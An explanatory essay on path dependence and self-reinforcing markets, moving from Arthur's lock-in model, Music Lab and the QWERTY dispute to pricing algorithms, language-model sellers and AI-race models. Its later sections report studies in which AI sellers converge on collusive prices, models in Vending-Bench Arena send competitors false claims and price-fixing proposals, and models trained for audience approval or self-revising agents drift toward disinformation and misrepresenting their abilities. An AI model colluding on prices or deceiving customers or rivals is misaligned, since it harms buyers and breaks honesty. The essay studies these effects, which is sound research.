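Suppose that buyers choose between technologies A and B by their own preference until one is ten users ahead, after which everyone chooses the leader. Before then, A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each buyer. Once A is ten ahead, its lead can only grow, which Arthur calls lock-in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that the lead is a random walk between two barriers and is certain to reach one of them eventually. In this example, that takes 100 buyers on average. When A leads by x users,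 its chance of winning is (x + 10)/20, which is 50 per cent at the start and 75 per cent when A is five ahead.

Tastes and returns are the same in every run, and only the order in which adopters arrive differs. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) concludes from an earlier version of the model that an observer who knows everything except that order can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one. The result depends on returns that keep rising. If the benefits of popularity level off early enough, both technologies can survive.

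The model also shows when someone could change the winner. Five free copies of B at the start raise B's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, but they have no effect when A is a thousand users ahead. Similarly, Arthur warned that when a government tries to keep two such technologies in balance, a small subsidy to the one that is behind does nothing, while a large subsidy may drive out the leader.

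A bad outcome can happen even without luck. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes, and A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier user, while B is worth 5 plus 2 for each earlier user. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B never gets a first user. Yet if everyone had chosen B, the seventh buyer would have had a product worth 17 instead of 16, and the difference would have grown with each later buyer.

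### What counts as the target

In the earlier example of buyers with mixed tastes, suppose A improves for everyone by as much as five extra users would improve it. People who already preferred A now switch to B only if B is 15 users ahead, and people who prefer B switch to A once A is five users ahead. A's chance of winning rises to 15/20, or 75 per cent.

Whether this market is an optimizing system depends on the target chosen, even when the buyers, products and rules are the same. If the target is for any one technology to take the market, every run reaches it, and giving away free copies only delays the result or changes the winner. But one run in four fails if the better technology has to win, because the market locks in the worse one and does not recover.

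Yudkowsky's measure puts numbers on the same contrast. If everyone followed their own taste, the chance that a hundred buyers in a row would all choose the same technology would be 1 in 2⁹⁹, so their agreement scores 99 bits. A win for the better technology scores only one bit, measured against a baseline in which either technology is equally likely to win. Most of the optimization in this market therefore goes into making buyers agree, and very little goes into selecting the better technology.

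How we define the states decides whether the market is path dependent, as with the awnings on the bakers' street. The market has one outcome if "everyone uses the same technology" is a single state, and two if "everyone uses A" and "everyone uses B" are separate states.

Arthur illustrates the point with an island where drivers have not yet chosen a side of the road. Once enough of them keep to one side, the rest must follow. Actual countries are rough repetitions of this process, although neighbours and colonial powers influenced many of them. Each country settled on one side, but Britain and Japan drive on the left while France and the United States drive on the right. It hardly matters which side a country settled on. But when one option is better, we can't infer that a standard is good from the fact that markets reliably produce one.

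### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Economic history seldom provides repeated runs, but experiments can. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The two experiments had 14,341 participants. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" that ran side by side, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, all starting with zero downloads.

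Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who could not see the download counts. This avoids arguments about taste, because it defines quality as what this audience would choose without influence. Two groups of people who choose independently will still differ a little by luck. To estimate that baseline, the researchers randomly split the independent group in two a thousand times and calculated the average difference.

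The worlds with visible counts differed from each other by significantly more than that. In all eight of these worlds in both experiments, downloads were also more unequal, with hits taking a larger share and failures a smaller one. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The ordered list made the counts more noticeable but also put popular songs where people look first, so the comparison can't separate the influence of other people's choices from the convenience of choosing from the top of a list.

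Quality limited the effect of luck. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only a 50 percent chance of finishing among the five most popular. For this market, "the winner is not one of the worst songs" is therefore a fairly good description of the target, and "the best song wins" is a poor one.

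Parallel worlds show whether runs end in the same place, but not whether a song recovers after a disturbance. Salganik and Watts tested that directly in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They let visitors establish a popularity ranking, then inverted it in two worlds and kept the true counts in a third. In the inverted worlds, the most popular song swapped download counts with the least popular, the second with the second from last, and so on. From then on, the site added real downloads to whatever count each song had, so the inversion perturbed the counts without changing the rules.

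The false ranking would have lasted if popularity worked like the Pólya urn, and the old ranking would have returned if quality determined everything. Most songs that were moved up the list attracted more downloads, and most that were moved down attracted fewer. The very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run, but the market did little to restore the order of the rest. Popularity matched quality less closely than in the world with true counts, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the list led them to songs they liked less. With only two inverted worlds and a limited number of visitors, the experiment cannot rule out that other good songs would also have recovered, given more time.

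### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known alleged case of a bad winner is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error so that its metal typebars would jam less often, and the Remington company began selling the machine in the 1870s. According to David, the United States had only about 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. One rival layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

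David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and developed on Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that would get them work. Retraining a typist was expensive, while fitting a different keyboard was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system, but he acknowledged that one case could not show how often this happens.

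QWERTY is the wrong system only if a better one exists. David's candidate was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. During the Second World War, the US Navy reported that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) examined this and other evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* and concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative.

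Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular account of research on the QWERTY and Dvorak keyboards, describes flaws in the Navy study. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 who received more training on QWERTY started at 29 words a minute and gained 28 per cent. But the report compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. It is also unclear how the Navy chose the typists, and Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment.

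A later government test, the General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956), compared ten typists who switched to Dvorak with ten who received the same instruction on the standard keyboard. The switchers needed more than 25 four-hour days to regain their old speed. In the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, Dvorak was about 2 to 6 per cent faster. If retraining takes 100 hours and raises speed by 5 per cent, a typist makes up that time only after 2,000 hours of typing, roughly a year of full-time work. A working typist could therefore sensibly refuse to switch even if Dvorak were slightly better.

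David's later reply, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, complained that sceptics dismiss the theory as "blackboard economics" and also demand that every case study show a large loss. The complaint is fair as a defence of the theory, since lock-in can occur whether the loss is large or small. On the keyboard itself, however, Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument, because nobody has produced sound evidence of a large loss. Both sides accept that the market settled on one layout and kept it. Computers can now change layout at the press of a switch, as David noted of the Apple IIc, but hardly anyone uses another one. This is evidence that the standard is robust, but it would be equally robust if it were the best possible layout.

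### Laboratory markets that abandon the worse platform

Experimenters set the payoffs, so there is no dispute about which product is better. In standard models, a whole market can settle on any platform, even an inferior one. *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested whether people actually get stuck on an inferior platform. Groups of four chose between two platforms for 15 periods. Each group had two types of participant, like buyers and sellers, with two people of each type. Participants gained from meeting the other type and lost from competing with their own. For the first five periods only one platform was open, usually the worse one.

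In one version, everyone earns 9 points a period if all four choose the better platform and 7 if all four choose the worse one. Anyone who chooses a platform alone earns 1, so both unanimous choices are equilibria. A group that starts on the worse platform can switch to the better one only if several people move at about the same time.

According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time, 80 people took part. They played 60 of these markets, and none settled on the worse platform. When the better platform arrived late and cost more to use, it took four periods to reach 90 per cent of the market, and then it kept that share. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting trapped on a worse platform lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace." *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) again found that markets moved to the more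 efficient platform when quality was the main difference.

That conclusion is too strong. Even if the 60 markets had been independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent, and the same people played in several of them. More seriously, the result depends on details of the payoffs that should not matter. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reproduced it with the original payoffs, then changed a single number, in an experiment with 108 people in all. They raised from 13 points to 24, before fees, the reward a player gets for using the worse platform with both members of the other type while the player's own rival is elsewhere. That situation cannot last, because the rival does better by following. The change does not alter anyone's best replies, and both outcomes in which everyone uses the same platform remain equilibria.

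Yet the better platform's share stayed below 30 per cent for the last ten periods, whereas nearly everyone had moved to it under the earlier design. Participants tended to repeat choices that had once paid well, and the large reward kept drawing them back to the worse platform, but they did not stay there. In the final set of periods, 27 per cent of them changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs, and groups rarely settled on one platform. This market therefore fails even the weak test that some platform wins. A head start for the worse platform also reduced the chance that people chose the better one by roughly ten percentage points, although this effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

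The experiments and the keyboard dispute differ in how earlier choices affect later ones. Hossain and Morgan's participants knew what each platform paid, chose again every period and could switch without losing anything they had built up. Visitors to Music Lab gained nothing by agreeing with each other, but they came only once and did not yet know which songs they would like, so a misleading download count could keep them from hearing a good one. Typists knew their keyboard well, but they had practiced on it for months and depended on the machines that employers already owned.

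Bozzo (2009) made a similar objection to Hossain and Morgan's design, whose payoffs leave out any benefit that builds up as people use a platform. Suppose each past use added 0.2 points to a platform's payoff. After four people had spent five periods on the worse platform, its payoff to each of them would be 7 + 20 × 0.2 = 11 points, against 9 for the untried one. They would have good reason to stay, and an observer who compared the platforms then would conclude that the better one had won.

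Arthur saw the same difficulty in the history of the car. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. Decades of production then improved the petrol engine, while hardly anyone was developing steam engines. We therefore cannot infer from the superiority of later petrol cars which engine would have been better if both had received the same investment.

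## AI sellers in simulated markets

Researchers can have software sellers play the same market game millions of times and stop them at any point to change a single price, whereas a real industry has only one history. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran such experiments in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using programs that set prices by trial and error. The programs started with no information about the market and could not exchange messages, yet they consistently ended up charging well above the competitive price.

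In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set their prices simultaneously in each round. A customer can buy from either firm or from neither. If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium and make a profit of 22.3 per 100 potential customers. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and make 33.7 from each firm. Calvano and colleagues measure how far profits rise from 22.3 towards 33.7, with 0 per cent as the competitive result and 100 per cent as monopoly.

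### How the sellers learn

The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. Each program keeps a table of estimates, with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. There are 15 possible prices, and a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with each round's profit counting 5 per cent less than the profit of the round before. After every round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

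new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best entry in the new situation).

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 32.3 a round. Keeping that price forever is worth 32.3/0.05 = 646. If the entry for cutting to 1.58 in one seller's table is 660, that seller makes the cut and earns 35.5 that round. But the rival responds, and the best entry in the new situation is only 620. The entry for cutting falls to 0.85 × 660 + 0.15 × (35.5 + 589) = 654.7. If the same thing happens each time, the entry drops below 646 after four cuts, and the seller then keeps its price.

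To fill in the table, the programs have to try prices that look bad. At first they choose entirely at random. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, the chance of a random choice falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, average profits settled between 70 and 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the setting examined most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

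### A forced price cut, round by round

Once a pair had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let it follow its own table again. The prices below are averages for pairs in which both sellers had settled at 1.78. The profits are calculated from the demand formula at those prices, per 100 potential customers.

| Round | Forced seller's price | Rival's price | Forced seller's profit | Rival's profit |
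|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 35.5 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 24.9 | 25.5 |

From round 3 both prices climb gradually, and in most cases they return to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced seller gains 3.2 in round 1 but loses 7.4 in round 2 alone. The cut lowers its discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent, and such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The size of the cut hardly matters. When the forced seller cuts its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers still drop to about 1.55 in the next round, well below 1.74.

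The researchers could also test the whole basin of attraction. In 92 per cent of sessions, the sellers returned to their long-run prices from all 225 situations. A trained pair of sellers is therefore an optimizing system by Flint's definition, with a small target set and a basin that usually covers every situation. If the 225 situations are equally likely under the baseline, a single pair of prices scores 7.8 bits.

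However, nobody could have predicted that pair of prices. The sessions in which both sellers settled on the same price were spread over ten of the fifteen possible prices, from 1.62 to 1.97. In more than a third of all sessions, prices kept repeating a short cycle. The learning is therefore path dependent. It reliably leads to prices well above 1.47, but the exact prices and the situations that lead back to them depend on the history of each pair of sellers.

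### Whether the rival is punishing the cut

Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. This matters because many economists call high prices "collusion" only when such a scheme protects them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this interpretation on 1,024 newly trained pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026). They reproduced the original pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices took about five rounds to return.

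They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival again cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response to price rises. Cutting prices in response to a rise can be part of an equilibrium, but it is an odd way to discourage undercutting. As a baseline, pairs of sellers using tables of random numbers returned to their earlier prices after a forced cut in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs, and took 14 rounds instead of 5. Much of the tendency to return therefore comes from following a fixed table that covers few situations. Training makes the return faster, more reliable and more likely to end at a high price.

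Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's final table. A price cut lasting one round lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan raised discounted profits by 17.5 per cent on average. On this view, prices stay high because the sellers have stopped experimenting and never discover the better plan. That is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which both sellers were already playing best responses in about half of the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only one changed price at a time, although Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response. Most of the new pairs also trained for a fixed two million rounds, rather than until they were stable as in the original. In five pairs that did train until stable, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent, but five pairs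 are too few to be conclusive.

Sellers may not need to punish deviations to keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers charge the high price in every situation, and others under which one deviation makes them return to the competitive price permanently. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) looks beyond Q-learning and argues that reasonable pricing algorithms can reach high prices even if they contain no threats.

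Whether the price war is a punishment doesn't matter for Flint's definition, because prices return either way. But it does affect what would stop them from returning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs and kept their tables fixed, average prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each seller's table kept prices high only with the partner it had trained with. A pair with fixed tables therefore doesn't fit Critch's definition of a robust agent-agnostic process, which would survive such an exchange of participants.

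Calvano and colleagues had tried the same swap with sellers that kept learning. Profits fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the way to monopoly, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. If the tables are fixed, a new partner changes the system's rules, because the tables determine how one round's prices lead to the next. If the sellers keep learning, the tables are part of the system's state, so a new partner perturbs that state, and the market largely recovers.

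### Slow learning and favourable settings

For settings in the middle of the range, learning took 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need eight years for that, although profits begin to rise much earlier. After analysing the algorithm in detail, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. They also object that the competitors must all use the same algorithm, start at the same moment and share the same settings and list of prices, even though the first alternative rule considered in the paper earns more. *Artificial Collusion* suggests that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to match their software so closely.

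Other results also depend heavily on the settings. In the original study, profits fell to less than 60 per cent of the way to the monopoly level when a firm entered and left the market at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the amount of training fixed and increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200, which lowered average prices from 64 to 23 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that experiment enough do not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

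These objections are strong against a forecast about real shops but weaker against the perturbation test, which only has to show that independent sellers can produce a market that returns to high prices. Whether real firms use software that behaves this way is a separate question, and language models have made it more urgent.

### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no long training in the market, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in the same kind of market. In each of 300 rounds, they gave each copy its unit cost, up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit but did not give it the demand formula or tell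 it that its rival was a computer program.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The profit-only version repeated that the model should avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The undercutting version mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the profit-only version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to monopoly profits. When asked, copies with the profit-only instructions consistently answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from what the wording emphasised, not from added information.

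This makes language-model sellers highly retargetable in Flint's sense. Changing a couple of sentences in their instructions shifts the prices the market settles at, while demand, costs and the model stay the same. The steering is also hard to attribute to competition alone, because whoever writes the instructions may affect prices without meaning to.

The high prices may partly reflect the models' plans to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset their simulations to an early round, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran them again. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. This experiment perturbed a plan rather than a price, and the evidence on how sellers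 respond to actual price cuts is statistical. In ordinary play, sellers tended to follow a rival's lower price with lower prices of their own for several rounds, but this pattern does not isolate cause and effect as a forced cut would.

The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, set to a high level of reasoning. The main results hold, so they were not peculiar to a 2023 model. They also hold when the competing firms use different pricing programs. However, Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that collusion weakens among the mixtures of models typical of real deployments. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which language-model firms chose quantities, as in Cournot's model, but sold several products. Those firms divided the products between them without exchanging messages.

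### Rival vending machines

In the newest experiments, the models do more than set prices. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which typically four models each run a vending business at the same location for a year. They buy stock, set prices and can email each other. They are told to make a profit but given no instructions for or against deception or collusion. The study covers 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 20 simulated years.

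Li and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,583 emails between competitors, and ordinary code to check factual claims against the simulator's records. They counted 12.6 per cent as misaligned, with at least one in every simulated year. About 65 per cent of these contained false factual claims, and about 21 per cent proposed or hinted at coordinated prices or similar arrangements. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Using two other models as judges gave similar overall rates.

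The false claims look more like carelessness than strategy. Summaries of the models' reasoning were available for 218 of the flagged emails and confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33. Most of those 33 were about collusion, and the main judge found no misaligned intention confirmed for any of the false factual claims. The summaries can omit intentions, but the models also sent most emails that made factual claims without checking the relevant records.

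The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10 per cent for every 30 simulated days, whereas they should have risen if rivalry steadily pushed sellers towards misconduct. The odds also fell within individual sellers' records, so the bankruptcy of the worst offenders cannot fully explain the decline. The odds of a misaligned reply were 65 per cent higher when a competitor had sent a misaligned email. This fits the idea that rivals encourage each other's misconduct, but it is an association and not the result of an intervention. Li and colleagues compared models with and without rivals only on profit, so their study shows how models behave in competition but not how much of that behaviour competition causes.

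### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models with openly available weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the choices of an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

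During training, a model wrote two messages based on the same source. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. Rejection fine-tuning trained the first model to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. Text feedback also trained it to predict what the 20 people had thought.

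El and Zou then had the trained models compete against their untrained versions. In the table, "extra wins" are percentage points above 50 per cent. The other rows give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged, averaged over three rounds of checking.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
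|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: extra wins | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: extra wins | – | 2.4 | 3.0 | – | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media: extra wins | – | 5.4 | 7.5 | – | 2.8 | 2.4 |
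| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

The trained models won more often in every case, and the flagged share rose in all but one combination of model and harm. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent on social media. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs some figures from different training methods or even different models. For elections, for example, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

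Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half, from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, but the model's wins barely increased. The rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 9 to about 14 of 1,024 pitches.

The measures of harm are rough as well. A message counted as disinformation if it included any number not in the source, whether or not the number was true. Populist language meant phrases such as "fight for the people", which can fairly describe what a candidate promises. Still, some examples are plainly false. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80. When El and Zou checked 100 examples by hand, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but less so on unsafe encouragement.

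El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to people. In 925 choices between sales pitches, 38 participants chose the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2 per cent of the time, close to its result with the simulated buyers. The test measured persuasion, but not whether people would notice false claims. El and Zou point out that real customers could punish fabrications because they know things that are not in the pitch.

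The harms depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, the models' average gains were at least as large in all three tasks. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased, by averages of 18 and 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 per cent. Training for approval therefore does not increase every kind of harm, and claims about its effects have to specify both the harm and the audience.

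It is also uncertain how far the results apply to stronger models. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini too, and its sales results improved, but they report only its win rates, not its harms. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task.

Later studies let agents adapt by other means. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), six language-model agents revised their own strategies while competing in 50 scenarios, and they moved towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents competing for contracts rewrote their own instructions and won more often by misrepresenting what they could do. The paper notes that each agent changed through its own reflection, without selection among a population. These results support El and Zou's general concern using a different method, but do not replicate the original experiment.

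### Separating training from rivalry

Every experiment in which sellers learn contains an explicit optimizer, such as a Q-learning rule, a fine-tuning procedure or an agent that revises its own instructions. To show that competition itself steers outcomes, researchers have to find out what it adds to the optimizer's effect.

In the pricing experiments, competition makes the sellers less effective at maximizing their joint profit. A single owner of both products would earn the most by charging the monopoly price, and a good learning program would find it. Splitting the products between two independent learners lowers profits to 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and adding more firms lowers them further. Profits stay that high only when the programs have memory and give enough weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs'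 memory, profits were only slightly above what the rounding of prices would produce. When they greatly reduced the weight on future profits, the figure fell to 16 per cent, of which rounding could account for about 12 points. The sellers were competing in all of these tests, so competition cannot explain the high prices without the kind of learning that accompanies it.

*Moloch's Bargain* does not allow a similar comparison. During training, the audience chose between two messages from the same model, so the model was competing with itself, as a monopolist does when it tests two versions of an advertisement. The model faced a rival seller, its untrained version, only after training, when the harmful habits had already formed. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes alignment failures to instructions to make a profit, which a firm without competitors can also give.

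Four training conditions would separate the effects, provided that the model, the source texts, the audience and the amount of training stayed the same:

| Which messages the model learns from | What a change from the row above would show |
|---|---|
| One of its own two drafts, picked at random | (starting point, with the effect of fine-tuning alone) |
| The one of its own two drafts that the audience prefers | The effect of seeking approval |
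| Its drafts that beat a rival whose messages never change | The effect of having a rival |
| Its drafts that beat a rival trained in the same way | The effect of rivals responding to each other |

El and Zou ran the condition in the second row and compared it with a model that had no extra training. If misrepresentation were 1.0 per cent in the first row and 1.4 per cent in each of the others, seeking approval would explain the whole increase, and breaking up a monopoly would not make its advertisements less honest. If misrepresentation instead reached 3 per cent in the last row and kept rising as each seller answered the other's exaggerations, rivalry would be causing most of the increase, much as Alexander describes. Researchers could then return one seller to honest messages partway through and see whether training against its rival made it dishonest again.

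Even this design would not show whether rivalry leads sellers to start learning. In all these experiments, the researchers decide that the sellers will learn and what they learn from. In a real market, a firm may start to train its model on customers' choices because a competitor has done so and is taking its business. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to let sellers decide whether to pay for training, and compare how many do so with and without a rival.

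## AI developers racing each other

The companies that build AI models compete too, and many people who work on AI safety think this makes them careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual argument. An advanced system is faster and easier to build if nobody worries about its safety, so developers who badly want to be first will take time and money away from safety research. This should hold whoever runs the companies, because the pressure comes from the race.

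In testable form, the claim is that rivalry moves developers with a wide range of starting attitudes towards less caution and earlier release, and moves them back there after interference. If so, developers should come to differ less on three variables. The time they spend testing a model before release should fall towards the least that customers and governments will tolerate. The conditions under which they promise to pause should become weaker and more alike. The gap between rival releases should shrink, but this is the weakest evidence of the three, because rivals who share chips, staff and published research would stay close together anyway. The natural baseline is a developer with no rivals, but there is none to observe.

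### A race that rewards risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking.

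Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. A larger field is more dangerous because each team wins less often, so it less often suffers from its own recklessness, while the advantage of cutting a corner stays the same.

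The formula only identifies an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach it by cutting their safety a little at a time in response to each other. For two teams, the best replies used for Cournot's firms can test this. If both start at complete safety, their successive replies are 0.82, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.57, falling towards 0.5. Teams that start below 0.5 become more careful. If both start with no precautions, their replies rise to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48. The race therefore meets Flint's definition, with 0.5 as the target and a basin that covers every starting level.

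In the model, the outcome also depends heavily on who is racing when there are two teams, but only slightly when there are five. If one of two teams insists on complete safety whatever happens, the other's best reply is a safety level of 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent. If one of five teams does the same, the other four settle near a level of 0.25, and the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent.

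Information makes things worse in most cases. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. With a lead of Δ and safety s, the leader loses if the runner-up cuts its own safety below s − Δ. The runner-up would then succeed with probability of about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It is content to lose only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows. With e = 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

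| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

Teams choose caution when skill matters far more than risk-taking or when they hardly mind losing to each other. Mergers reduce the risk in most settings. Exceptions include the third and fourth columns, where extra teams slightly reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Secrecy about capabilities is mostly protective in this model, though public information can be safer when μ and e are both low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the concern that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate harder, but the model does not include the public.

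### When careless teams take over

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that copy whatever does well, whereas Armstrong's teams work out their best choice. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance one step per round, while unsafe teams pay nothing and advance s steps, where s is now a speed greater than 1. The first team to complete a set number of steps wins the prize. With probability p, an unsafe team suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

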